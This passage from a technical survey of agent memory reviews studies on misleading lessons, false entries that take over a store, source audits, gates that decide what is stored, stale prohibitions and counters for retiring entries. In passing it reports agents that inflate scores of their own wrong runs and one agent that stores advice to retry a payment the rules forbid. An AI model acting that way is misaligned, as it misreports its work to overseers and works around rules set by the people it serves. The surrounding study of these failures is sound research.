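| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
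| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol (each) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

Three models never chose the worse tool. In one of its lessons, Claude Opus 5.5 called a single failure "expected variance" and recommended keeping the better tool. Each model read only its own lessons, so the differences between models could come from how they write lessons or how they read them.

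Of the six models at the top of the table, the note clearly helped three, and the shared instruction helped all but Mistral Large 4. The test was easy for both remedies, though, because the better tool never really got worse, so an instruction that discourages change did no harm. After a real change, such as the new unit in the drain_server call, that instruction might keep the agent from learning what it needs to know.

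Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 almost never followed the bare instruction to use the worse tool (0 and 4 of 1,024 answers, respectively). But the lessons misled both models in more than 10% of runs after a chance failure. A developer who tested the models only with planted instructions would have missed this problem.

The agents in the experiment could easily notice a bad lesson because they always had the complete log, whereas many real agents have only the lesson. But the experiment does not measure how often real agents face two interchangeable tools and a misleading failure.

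### A run's outcome is weak evidence about an entry

Write-back can also change an existing entry, for example by removing it after a failed run. Doing this well requires determining whether the entry contributed to the result. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) studied this in 8,000 runs in which GPT-6 Luna repaired software with one of three memory systems. A judge model followed each retrieved entry through the rest of the run. It counted an entry as acted on only if evidence linked the agent's action to the entry rather than to the agent's existing knowledge. It then looked for evidence that the action had helped or harmed.

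Entries helped the agent in 383 runs with a known result, but 89 of these failed (23.2%). Entries harmed its work in 16 runs, but 5 of these succeeded (31.3%). In one of the five, a stored skill for a different bug sent the agent to the wrong part of a documentation tool. A test revealed the mistake, and the agent then fixed the right part. In one failed run with a helpful entry, the agent used the entry to repair one of two errors but left the other, although the entry advised repairing both.

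A successful run is weak evidence that an entry helped. Runs with helpful entries succeeded 76.8% of the time, compared with 73.0% for the agent without memory. Many of the helpful entries also came up in easy tasks, as 260 of the 383 runs were on tasks that the agent had solved in all four attempts without memory.

A failure is better evidence of harm, since 11 of the 16 runs with a harmful entry failed. But nearly 2,200 of the 8,000 runs failed, and the judge found a harmful entry in only about one in 200 of those. A program that blamed the retrieved entries for each failure would nearly always be wrong, and counters that credit or debit entries after every run are noisy for the same reason.

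Comparing a run with attempts without memory does not reliably show whether an entry helped or harmed. In 71 cases the agent succeeded with memory on a task that it had failed in all four attempts without it, but the judge found a helpful entry in only 6 of them. In 87 cases the reverse happened, and only one involved a harmful entry. In most of these runs the agent had not acted on any entry, so the changes probably came from ordinary variation between runs.

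Whether an entry is true does not determine whether it helps. The available evidence contradicted only 3 of the 16 harmful entries. Ten entries made false claims but still helped, for instance because testing a suggested fix revealed the real cause of a bug. Lessons from failed runs can be useful too. Xu and colleagues could trace 331 helpful entries to runs with known results, and 73 of these came from failed runs, so a program that learned only from successes would have lost more than a fifth of them.

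These counts depend on a judge model whose input also included the correct repair for each task. The judge could not determine the effect of 213 of the 714 entries that the agent acted on, and 16 harmful runs are too few to estimate the rate of harm precisely. Still, tracking an entry across repeated uses can reveal more than a single run does. Two entries in one memory system accounted for 7 of its 10 harmful uses, and both did harm every time the agent acted on them.

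### Writing and storing the lesson

A lesson can be literally true and still mislead the agent. Song and colleagues report such a case from an early version of Hippo. The task was to list the repositories with more than 100 stars to which a user had contributed. The correct answer was "N/A", and the model that wrote the lesson had access to it. The lesson was to return "N/A" if no repository exceeded the threshold, which is correct but doesn't explain how to find out whether any repository does.

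The agent retrieved this lesson for three related tasks and answered "N/A" each time, although some repositories met the condition. All eight attempts at each task failed. A later version of Hippo hid the correct answer from the lesson writer and stopped using lucky successes as good examples. Its lesson was to open the project list, sort it by stars and check the numbers. With this lesson, all eight attempts at each task succeeded. Since the researchers made both changes together, the case doesn't show which one was responsible.

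A single run also rarely shows whether the agent had a bad plan or carried out a good plan badly. Hippo therefore runs each task eight times with the same memory and compares the attempts. If all eight succeed for good reasons, it writes nothing. Otherwise it looks for the decisions that separate the successes from the failures, or for a shared mistake if all eight failed. Song and colleagues tested several versions on WebArena with GPT-5.6 Sol.

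| How the system writes and stores lessons | Success |
|---|---|
| No memory | 64.2% |
| A separate summary of each attempt, append only | 61.3% |
| One lesson from comparing attempts, append only | 70.1% |
| One lesson from comparing attempts, repeated rewriting of old entries | 54.6% |
| One lesson from comparing attempts, adding and deleting whole entries | 72.9% |

Lessons written from separate attempts gave slightly worse results than no memory, while lessons from comparisons helped. Letting a model repeatedly edit and merge old entries lowered scores by more than 15 points compared with appending, perhaps because a model tends to drop the conditions attached to a lesson when it rewrites it. The best version of the program leaves an entry's text unchanged until it replaces the whole entry.

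Comparisons were more useful when the attempts had different results. Lessons from tasks on which all eight attempts had failed raised success on later tasks by an average of 3.3 points. The gain was 13.0 points when most but not all attempts had failed, and 23.0 when most had succeeded. These groups contain different tasks, so the lessons may not account for all of the difference.

The method is hard to use outside a test environment because an agent can't deploy the same software to production eight times to see what happens. Hippo's judge also received the correct answers on WebArena. It did not receive them on a set of software repairs, where Hippo still raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 81.5% to 88.5%.

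Song and colleagues had agents learn from a long series of coding tasks. ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory helped at first, but later did worse than no memory while their stores kept growing. After 400 tasks, ReasoningBank held 665 entries and Hippo held 83. On unseen tasks, Hippo succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 66% for a version that only appended entries. The researchers suggest that new entries crowded out useful older ones and that the agents kept retrieving wrong lessons.

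### How an error reinforces itself

Agents tend to repeat what they retrieve. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025), cited by Nakayashiki, found that this "experience-following behavior" spreads errors in memory to later tasks. If the deployment agent follows its tip and skips the confirmation question again, it may record another apparent success. The store would then contain two entries in favour of skipping, both based on the same mistake. Self-grading makes this worse. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026), also cited by Nakayashiki, found that agents gave wrong runs inflated scores and later reused them.

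The robot experiments show how closely an agent can follow its notes. On tasks where the objects always started in the same places, 76% of the robot's arm movements in a typical successful run ended within a centimetre of a position in the notes, compared with 3% without the notes. In the nut-tightening task, the robot followed the stored positions for more than half of its movements in each of the 14 successful runs and six failed runs. The notes were useful because the robot followed them, but following them also reproduced failures.

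Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied what happens when the loop continues for a long time. Their agent answers questions from an append-only store of true and false entries, and then adds its answer as a new entry. Let *f* be the share of entries that are false, *n* the size of the store, and *G*(*f*) the probability that the next entry is false. Each new entry then changes the false share, on average, by

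Δ*f* ≈ (*G*(*f*) − *f*) / *n*

If 20% of the entries in the store are false, that share grows as long as more than 20% of new entries are false. It slowly falls if fewer are, because the new true entries dilute the old errors.

The model's contribution is the copy function γ(φ), the probability that the agent repeats the falsehood when a share φ of the retrieved entries is false. Chen and colleagues measured this function for each model and compared it with a threshold. In the basic setting, with one new entry per step and *k* entries retrieved at random, the threshold is

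γ<sub>crit</sub> = 1/*k*

When few entries in the store are false and the program retrieves five at a time, the false share rises if the agent repeats a retrieved false entry in more than about 20% of cases. Suppose that 2% of the entries are false. About 10% of retrievals then include a false entry. If the agent repeats it in 30% of those cases, about 3% of new entries are false, and the false share rises. If the agent repeats it in only 10% of those cases, about 1% of new entries are false, and the share falls. At 20%, about 2% of new entries are false, and the share stays the same. This assumes that the agent always answers correctly when every retrieved entry is true.

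Whether a model was above or below the threshold correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 39 of 40 runs with invented facts and 353 of 360 runs with real ones. Knowledge from training made the models less likely to repeat false entries. When every retrieved entry was false, they repeated the falsehood 71.1% of the time for the facts they had learned least well and 41.1% of the time for those they had learned best.

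### Two end states

Chen and colleagues found that in nearly all runs, the memory store ended near one of two extremes. Either true answers took over, or false ones did, which the researchers call capture. When 90% of the entries were false at the start, only 3.6% of 220 runs ended in the range between the two extremes, whereas an even spread would have put 20.6% there. The average false share was close to the final share in only 8.2% of the runs, so a developer who tracks only that average could miss both outcomes.

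An append-only store also keeps the false share below 100%, because true entries are never deleted. If a store starts with nine false entries and one true one, and the agent adds 150 false entries, 159 of 160 are false, or 99.4%. The agent then rarely retrieves the true entry. Falsehoods also took over in 85.0% of runs with larger models, which the researchers describe as frontier-scale. The researchers had predicted less than half. Falsehoods took over in all 20 runs with one of these models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it is an old model by the standards of late 2026.

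A model that answers wrongly from a corrupted memory store may still be able to answer correctly. Chen and colleagues found that the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts was 38.3 percentage points higher than the success rate of a single attempt.

The first few steps usually settled the direction of a run, so early checks helped more than late ones. In all five models, for a fixed number of verified true entries, the timing of those entries mattered more than their share of the store. This may be because one entry changes a small store more than a large one, although the researchers' version of this explanation failed its test. For the deployment agent, the timing result suggests checking the first few records of a new procedure against the servers' status pages before the agent begins to reuse them.

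A consistency filter made the problem worse. Such a filter admits a new entry only if it passes a test of agreement, on the assumption that errors will stand out. When most of the store is false, the true answer stands out instead, so the filter favours false entries. With the filter, the store ended 99.3% false for every model. Marking entries with their origin changed the results only if the marks were related to whether the entries were true.

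Some runs reach neither of the two end states. Among runs on real facts, those that accumulated several different false answers ended in the middle range 6.4 times as often as the others. The retrieval method matters even more. The main experiments retrieved entries at random, and retrieving them by similarity instead changed the capture rate by 50 percentage points. Most agents retrieve by similarity, so neither the 1/*k* threshold nor the capture rates apply directly to their stores.

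## Checking entries against their sources

A filter that compares entries with one another cannot detect an error that most of the store shares, so an auditor has to go back to the evidence. An entry's provenance, its recorded link to its source, shows where to look. That link records a historical fact, so it stays correct even when the world changes. As Xiong and colleagues point out, a genuine booking confirmation is still traceable after someone cancels the booking.

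Provenance therefore leaves three questions open:

- Did the evidence available at the time of writing support the entry?
- Is the source still the current record on the matter?
- Did anyone open the source before acting on the entry?

The deployment agent's tip about skipping the confirmation question never had enough support, while the entry on PostgreSQL 14 was fully supported by a source that is no longer current. If nobody opens either source, the agent will follow both entries. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to trace an agent's evidence, argues that a store should also record how long an entry is valid, what it conflicts with and how it influences later actions.

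### Too little evidence cited, or too much concluded

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined the support for 400 entries that models had written from long conversations. Their procedure, DerivAudit, splits each entry into everything that must hold for the whole entry to be true. "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" requires evidence of the move, of the job, and of the job being the reason. If *O*(*m*) is the set of these requirements for an entry *m*, and *E* is the evidence, then

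*E* supports *m* if and only if *E* supports every *o* in *O*(*m*)

DerivAudit applies this test once with only the passages the entry cites, and once with up to 12 more passages from earlier in the conversation, found by keyword search. Two instances of a model label each requirement, and a third settles disagreements. Human reviewers agreed with 96.0% of the labels in a sample.

An entry can be true even when it cites too few of its sources. Suppose the deployment agent writes "Backups start at 02:00 and take 20 minutes" and cites only the message that gives the starting time. An earlier log gives the duration, but a check against the cited message alone would reject the entry.

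An entry can also combine facts from the source into a claim the source doesn't support. In one of the conversations, Sharon Brown hopes to found a sports academy, and a separate passage describes her friends and contacts as supportive. The model wrote that she was actively building the academy with their support. The history doesn't show that she had started building it or that anyone was supporting that work.

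| Result | LoCoMo conversations | HaluMem conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Cited passages support the entry | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| Cited passages are insufficient | 42.5% | 51.0% |
| Share of insufficient cases that the wider history supports | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| Entry has support, counting the wider history | 79.5% | 77.0% |

So most entries that looked unsupported were true but badly cited. Between 17% and 21% of all entries still had no support, although the keyword search may have missed some evidence.

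An error can also go unnoticed when an entry cites too little of its source. In another conversation, Tim was learning the violin and had been playing the piano again for about four months, but the entry gave four months as the time he had been learning the violin. The cited passages seemed to support this, and the mistake was visible only in the wider history.

Liu and Zhao then had three models decide which entries to store. Of the 391 entries with a settled label, 313 were supported and 78 were not. Each cell shows the share of unsupported entries the model accepted, followed by the share of supported entries it accepted.

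| Model | Cited passages | Wider history | Wider history, with requirements listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 84.6% / 90.4% | 80.8% / 90.1% | 76.9% / 90.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.7% / 83.7% | 76.9% / 97.1% | 59.0% / 93.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% / 94.6% | 89.7% / 97.4% | 88.5% / 97.4% |

Even the best combination accepted 59% of the unsupported entries. More history helped Gemma and Llama to keep true entries, but it also made them accept more false ones. A controlled test suggests that plausible but insufficient passages cause this problem, rather than the amount of text. When Qwen saw an invalid entry alongside several such passages, it accepted the entry in 65% to 88% of cases, depending on the method of checking. When irrelevant passages of the same length replaced them, it did so in at most 10% of cases.

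With a longer checklist, two of the three models made the opposite error and rejected most valid entries. Liu and Zhao had the models check four additional statements, all true and well supported, along with each valid entry. Qwen's acceptance rate barely changed (99.4% to 98.1%), but Llama's fell from 97.4% to 35.5% and Gemma's from 93.3% to 2.6%. Removing a valid entry raised the failure rate on questions that depended on it by 93 to 99 percentage points, about as much as a distorted entry did on the questions it affected. All three are open models of moderate size, and stronger ones may judge better.

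### Gates that decide what to store

A promotion gate decides whether a candidate becomes a memory entry. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces one for lessons, called Execute–Distill–Verify (EDV).

1. Two agents built on different models each attempt the task twice, without seeing each other's work.
2. A third model compares the four runs and proposes lessons, with the conditions under which each applies.
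3. The two models that performed the task vote separately on each lesson, with all four runs as evidence. The program stores a lesson only if both approve.

The gate is meant to stop an agent from turning its own mistake into advice. In the paper's example, a customer service agent tries to pay for a changed reservation with travel certificates, which the rules forbid, and the system rejects the payment. The agent concludes that it took the steps in the wrong order, so it stores advice to reorder them and try the forbidden payment again.

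On online shopping tasks, human annotators found such endorsed mistakes in 22.0% of the lessons an agent wrote from a single run of its own. The rate was 16.0% with ReasoningBank, 11.0% with a version of ReasoningBank that compares four runs, and 5.0% with EDV.

The vote also discards good advice. Requiring both approvals removed 88.0% of the wrong candidate lessons and 18.0% of the correct ones, raising the share of correct lessons from 80.0% to 96.5%. This trade-off seems to have been worthwhile. On customer service tasks not used to build the memory, agents succeeded 85.1% of the time with EDV, 81.1% with the four-run ReasoningBank and 76.4% without memory. Most of that gain probably came from the steps before the vote, since adding the vote raised success on the shopping tasks only from 87.1% to 88.6%.

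The reviewers only read the existing runs, whereas the stricter version of TEPA tries an entry out before activating it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that two models may share an error, and that each reviewer may still make the mistaken assumption behind its own run.

### When repetition is not evidence

If five agents report the same claim, they may have found it independently, or they may all have copied one outdated note. *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) describes GovMem, a gate that tries to tell these cases apart. It groups reports that share a source, a prompt, a tool or an earlier event, and counts each group as one piece of support. It then searches for counterevidence and checks where the claim applies. Finally, it promotes the claim, rejects it or sends it to a person for review.

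Qi and colleagues tested it on 120 human-labelled candidates from their own project's records. The false promotion rate is the share of promoted candidates that were unsafe to store.

| Gate | Promoted | False promotion rate | Safe candidates promoted | Sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count distinct sources and check scope | 105 | 0.371 | 98.5% | 4.2% |
| GovMem | 31 | 0.032 | 44.8% | 69.2% |
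| GPT-5.5 as judge | 72 | 0.097 | 97.0% | 37.5% |
| Review everything without independent support | – | 0.033 | 88.1% | 49.2% |

The fall from 0.371 to 0.032 is based on few cases, since 0.032 is one error in 31 promotions. On the 35 candidates held out from development, the rate was 0.111, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.375. GovMem left 83 of the 120 candidates for people to decide. The simple rule in the last row was about as safe, promoted nearly twice as many of the safe candidates and needed fewer reviews.

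A harder test used records from two public coding agents. Human reviewers examined 133 high-impact candidates, including 72 that the gate had promoted and 11 that had passed an additional check for signs of verification. They rejected 114, including all 11 that had passed the additional check, and left 19 for further review. They found none safe to promote automatically. The supposed evidence of verification was usually standard output from a testing tool, a file listing or the agent's own account of its debugging. Qi and colleagues chose these candidates because they looked suspicious or borderline, so the result does not give a rejection rate for ordinary entries. The two reviewers initially gave the same label to only 58.6% of the candidates, but they never both judged the same candidate safe.

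*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested several gates in teams of six agents that shared a memory store. Three rules that discount copied claims, including the simple review rule from GovMem's study, admitted 12% to 31% of the false candidates and 5% to 13% of the true ones. True claims also spread by copying, so these rules block them too. A rule that relied on the declared type of source, somewhat like LEDGER's ranking, admitted 12% to 16% of false candidates and 13% to 48% of true ones. None of the practical rules consistently rejected false claims across exact copies, paraphrases, and paraphrases labelled as authoritative.

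### What agents choose to check

These gates check an entry when the agent writes it, so they cannot establish whether its source will still be current months later. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* tested whether agents find out on their own if sources are still current when they can open only a few of them.

The agent works for a software company and inherits six one-line entries, each linked to an archived record. On day 76, with business declining, it is allowed to open the records behind two entries, and it names the action it intends to take. On day 79, a competitor cuts its prices again, and the agent chooses one of five actions.

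According to one entry, promotional pricing brought in 31% more accounts but reduced renewals, and should not be repeated. In half of the runs, this advice is withdrawn in a record from day 68. The reported drop in renewals was an analysis error, and the company now approves discounts as a response to price competition. An agent that opens the entry's source sees the old record with the new one beneath it, so it can find the change with a single check.

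The main runs used six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and a later panel added ten more. In the first two runs, the six models opened the source of the prohibition 20.1% and 23.1% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected from picking two entries at random. When the researcher replaced the prohibition with a neutral remark, the models checked the same entry 66.9% and 72.9% of the time. The models therefore checked an entry less often when it read as settled.

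In one run, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned to improve the in-product messages for new customers and chose to check two entries that supported this plan. In the same answer, it dismissed promotional pricing because of reported harm to renewals, but did not check that report. An earlier study by the same author also found that agents concentrate their checks on entries that support their current plan.

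After the withdrawal, 77.3% of decisions in the main run still followed the old prohibition. The figure was 74.7% in a repeat with new wording and in a second scenario about choosing a supplier. Agents that opened the right source nearly always acted on the correction. In the main run, all 32 agents that opened it did so, compared with 2 of the 118 that did not.

### Redirecting one of the two checks

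The researcher then replaced one of the agent's two checks with the source of the prohibition. The table shows how often the decision agreed with the current record after the withdrawal.

| Run | Agent chooses both checks | One check redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | 22.7% | 96.7% |
| New wording | 25.3% | 98.0% |
| Choice of supplier, first version | 25.3% | 86.7% |
| Choice of supplier, corrected | 24.0% | 97.3% |
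| Main scenario, conditions in mixed order | 16.0% | 96.7% |
| Ten further models | 36.8% | 98.8% |

In the first supplier scenario, agents had a reason not to switch because they faced a three-day deadline and bringing in a new supplier took six weeks. Redirecting a check to another record had little or no effect. When the prohibition was still in force, opening its source hardly changed the agents' decisions.

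The size of the gain depended on how often a model already checked the source unaided. Claude Opus 5 never did so in the main run and gained 88 points, while Claude Sonnet 5 failed to check 24% of the time and gained 16. Among the ten other models, the failure rate ranged from 12% for Grok 4.6 to 100% for two models.

This experiment measures how much error a better choice of checks could remove without additional checks. The intervention is not a method for scheduling checks, because it relies on the researcher's knowledge of which entry mattered. A program that already knew which prohibition had lapsed could correct the entry without checking it. The experiment also does not prove that the agents chose badly on average. If prohibitions seldom lapse, checking other entries first may be reasonable, and the study does not measure how often they lapse in real stores.

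### One sentence of instruction

A usable rule cannot depend on knowing which entry is stale. In the study's first attempt, the models saw the date of the latest source record beside each entry. Three of the six sources had changed. The dates did not clearly help, as the models checked the lapsed prohibition 15.3% of the time with them and 19.3% without. Many used a check on a different changed source, whose new record only confirmed the entry.

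A one-sentence instruction to prefer entries that state a limit or prohibition on one of the actions under consideration worked much better. In a store with three such entries, one of them stale, agents with two checks opened the right source 99.7% of the time, compared with 10.0% without the instruction. After the withdrawal, all 150 decisions followed the current record, up from 16. An instruction of the same form to prefer the oldest entries had no effect.

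The rule directs checks to entries that block an action, which helps with wrong prohibitions that survive because nobody tests them. But it does not identify which prohibitions are stale. When allowed only one check, the agents checked the lapsed prohibition 43.7% of the time, not far above the 33.3% expected from choosing at random among the three. Individual models ranged from 12% to 96%. In a store with fifty relevant prohibitions, an agent following the rule would still have little guidance on which one to check.

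The wording of an instruction to verify an entry also affects whether a model follows it. In *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory*, Nakayashiki (2026) placed a line in the store that indicated which entry to verify first. When the line gave only the entry's identifier, Claude Opus 5 followed it in none of 40 runs. When it described the kind of entry to check, the model followed it in all 40. Adding the identifier in brackets after the description reduced this to none in a later set of 40. Across six models, the description did better than the identifier by 35.0 points, but across nine others by only 7.2. In a follow-up that included the final decision, the description moved Claude Opus 5 towards the current record and Claude Fable 5.1 away from it. Developers would therefore have to test such a line on the model they use.

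### Would it be simpler to check everything?

An agent with six entries could open all six sources and never miss a withdrawal. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* found that the problem nearly disappeared when agents had more checks, which supports this objection.

| Checks allowed | Agents opened the right source | Random choice | Gain from redirecting one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% | – |
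| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% | 76.7 points |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% | 54.0 points |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% | 10.7 points |

The experiment also imposed the limit of two checks. The stated reason was scarce staff time, but there was no figure for the resources each check would need. Whether an agent can check everything depends on the resources a check takes and how reliable it is.

Some checks take little work. GitHub (2026) stores facts about a software project for its coding assistant, Copilot, with references to the lines of code that support them. Before the agent uses a fact, it reads those lines in the current version of the project. The stored fact still saves work, because it tells the agent where to look. This check can miss a change elsewhere in the code that makes the fact false but leaves the cited lines unchanged. GitHub chose it over regular cleaning of the whole store, which it expected to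 be complex and expensive. As a further precaution, entries expire after 28 days, according to GitHub's announcement of the feature (2026).

Checks by people take far more work, and GovMem's reviewers would have had to examine more than two thirds of the candidates. Checks by a model take less work, but making them more thorough can make them worse. In Liu and Zhao's tests with Qwen, checking each requirement separately used 2.2 times as many tokens as judging the whole entry, but detected 29.1% of unsupported relations instead of 60.8%. With Gemma, separate checks detected slightly more unsupported relations (98.7% against 93.7%) but kept fewer of the valid entries that drew on several passages (76.9% against 92.3%).

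*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of costs. In its simulated worlds, an agent publishes software libraries and other items. Before publishing an item, the agent can call a tool that always reports correctly whether the item passes verification, or rely on an earlier result in memory. A library may depend on a model signed with a security key. If someone revokes the key, the library no longer passes, but the notice mentions only the key. Nothing in it links the key to the library's stored result, which was true when the agent wrote it.

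An agent with a memory of separate facts published 62% of the items that had become invalid in this way. The Tether system stores with each result the exact versions it depends on. If any of them fails or a newer version appears, Tether marks the result as unsettled, and the agent checks the item again. With Tether, the agent published 0.3% of the invalid items and used 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Discarding all stored results after any failure was just as safe but took 32% more checks than Tether.

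Checking everything therefore takes about 1.6 times as many checks as tracking dependencies. That may be acceptable for a quick signature check, but not for a laboratory test. Tracking dependencies also requires complete provenance. Tether has a model extract the dependencies from the conversation, and the model found 99.8% of them when the user stated them alongside the results. When the user stated them in a separate session, the agent published between 9.4% and 22.1% of the invalid items. An agent whose dependency records are this incomplete would do better to check every item if a bad release can't be withdrawn.

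## Using outcomes to decide when to trust or retire an entry

An entry's results can reveal a problem before anyone checks its source. Suppose the deployment agent's store contains a table of which server holds each service's logs. If the company moves some services, the agent will start looking for logs in the wrong places, and these failures are evidence that the table is stale. But even a good entry sometimes fails, so the program needs a rule for when to retire an entry, or stop using it.

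Many rules for forgetting ignore outcomes. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* describes forgetting by age, by frequency of use and by a model's rating of importance. A rule that keeps frequently used entries would protect the log table because the agent keeps consulting it.

### Counting votes

ExpeL (Zhao et al.) gives each new rule a count of two. An upvote or an edit adds one, a downvote subtracts one, and the program removes the rule when its count reaches zero. A model casts these votes while comparing past runs, with instructions to upvote a rule that is strongly relevant to the task and downvote one that contradicts or duplicates another. The count therefore reflects the model's opinion of a rule more than verified results.

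*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ACE that counts how often each entry has been marked helpful or harmful. The model makes these marks as it solves a task, based on which entries helped and which misled it. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reports that ACE's released code flags an entry once it has at least one harmful mark and at least as many harmful marks as helpful ones.

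*When to Forget* (2026) proposes a similar pair of counters that record how often tasks succeeded or failed after the program retrieved an entry. The paper proves that, under stated assumptions, the estimate converges on the success rate of those tasks. That rate is only loosely related to the entry's quality, since tasks often fail for other reasons. A lifetime average is also slow to reflect a change in that rate, so TEPA adds a test of recent outcomes.

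### Detecting a change

Zhou and colleagues avoid the first of these problems by studying entries that a verifier can check directly. Each entry replaces several steps of reasoning with a single lookup, and the verifier checks the entry's answer regardless of how the rest of the task goes. Deciding when to retire an entry then becomes the standard statistical problem of detecting a change in its failure rate.

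One solution is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. The program keeps a running score *S* for each entry. A failure raises the score, a success lowers it, and the score never falls below zero:

*S*<sub>new</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>old</sub> + points for the latest outcome)

When the score reaches a threshold, the program retires the entry. If the entry was still healthy, this is a false alarm. With a higher threshold, the program raises fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change.

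The points should reflect how strongly each outcome suggests a change. Suppose the log table normally fails in 5% of uses, but the failure rate rises to 25% after the company moves about a fifth of its services. The likelihood ratio of an outcome is its probability if the entry is stale divided by its probability if the entry is healthy.

| Outcome | Probability if healthy | Probability if stale | Likelihood ratio | Logarithm |
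|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5 | ln(0.25/0.05) = 1.609 |
| Success | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.789 | −ln(0.95/0.75) = −0.236 |

The likelihood ratios of independent outcomes multiply, so their logarithms add, and the program can use the logarithms as points. A failure adds 1.609 points and a success subtracts 0.236, so one failure should count as much as about seven successes (1.609/0.236 = 6.8).

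Zhou and colleagues show that a clipped counter, one that cannot rise above a fixed maximum, is a CUSUM in another form. If a confidence value rises after each success, falls after each failure and stops at 1, its distance below 1 grows with failures, shrinks with successes and never goes below zero, like *S*. Every such counter is therefore the right detector for some particular change. Its points determine which change, but whoever set them may never have considered this.

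For a counter that gives successes and failures equal weight, the implied change follows from setting the two logarithms equal. Let *q*<sub>0</sub> be the healthy failure rate and *q*<sub>1</sub> the stale one:

ln(*q*<sub>1</sub>/*q*<sub>0</sub>) = ln((1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)/(1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>)), which gives *q*<sub>1</sub> = 1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>

So for an entry that normally fails 5% of the time, equal votes are right only if it fails 95% of the time once it is stale. They suit a log table that has become almost entirely wrong, but not one that is wrong for a fifth of the services.

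### Why equal votes miss a partial change

The average change in score per use shows the problem. The table rounds the correct weights to seven points for a failure and one point for a success.

| Points | Healthy entry (5% failures) | Stale entry (25% failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90 | 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.50 |
| Seven to one | 0.35 − 0.95 = −0.60 | 1.75 − 0.75 = +1.00 |

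With equal votes, the score still tends to fall after the change, but more slowly, so the program retires the entry only if an unlucky run of failures pushes the score up to the threshold. With seven-to-one weights, the score rises steadily, by about one point per use, until it reaches the threshold.

If both thresholds allow one false alarm in about 160,000 healthy uses, the seven-to-one rule detects the change after 41 uses on average, and equal votes detect it after about 230. Allowing only one false alarm in 3 million raises these averages to 54 and about 700, so the stricter limit delays detection much more with equal votes.

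The best ratio depends on both failure rates, so seven to one will not suit every case. In tests with real model errors, Zhou and colleagues found 217 cases in which an entry's failure rate rose, on average from about 7% to 33%. Their formula predicted a weight of 4.8, and the best weights they tried were 5 and 7. Equal votes took 1.2 to 1.5 times as long. Unequal weights are thus a moderate improvement when an entry becomes partly unreliable, but they matter little when it becomes wrong more than half the time, because equal votes did almost as well as the best fixed weight in those cases.

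### Credit that never runs out

The counters in ExpeL and ACE have no maximum, which is a more serious flaw. If the program counts each checked use of the log table as a vote, 300 uses with 15 failures raise an ExpeL-style count from 2 to 272. After the change, three quarters of the votes are still positive, so the count keeps rising by half a point per use on average.

An entry may survive even without any saved credit. Suppose the log table becomes stale right after the program stores it, with a count of two. A count that rises with probability 0.75 and falls with probability 0.25 eventually loses a net point with probability 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. To reach zero it has to lose two, so

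*P*(never retired) = 1 − (1/3)² = 0.89

The corresponding figure for ACE's rule is 0.50. With a count of ten, the probability of the program ever retiring the entry is (1/3)<sup>10</sup>, or about 1 in 59,000.

If the stale entry fails more than half the time, the count does fall, but it starts from the total the entry has already built up. One entry in the tests had a count of 333 when its failure rate rose to 63%. At that rate, the count would have taken about 1,250 more checked uses to reach zero, and only 346 remained in the test.

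Letting confidence fade with time can retire reliable entries that the agent rarely uses. Zhou and colleagues examined a published rule under which an entry's confidence shrinks slightly with every task, whether or not the agent uses the entry. The rule retires any entry that goes unused for 163 tasks, however reliable it is. An entry that the agent needs for 1% of its tasks would last about four uses on average.

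### Testing an entry before trusting it

A program also needs a rule for when to start relying on an entry. Zhou and colleagues first run each new entry in the background. The agent reasons through the task afresh and acts on that answer, while the program records the answer the entry would have produced. A verifier checks the entry's answer on a random sample of tasks. The agent begins to answer from the entry alone only once the evidence is strong enough, a step they call certification.

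In the simplest version, the program tests whether the entry's reliability is 0.95 (good) or 0.75 (not good enough). The evidence starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.95/0.75 ≈ 1.27, and each failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. The program trusts the entry when the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the accepted risk of trusting a bad entry. For δ = 0.05, that threshold is 20. If the entry's reliability is 0.75 or lower, the probability that the evidence ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so the program can look at the evidence after every check without exceeding the accepted risk.

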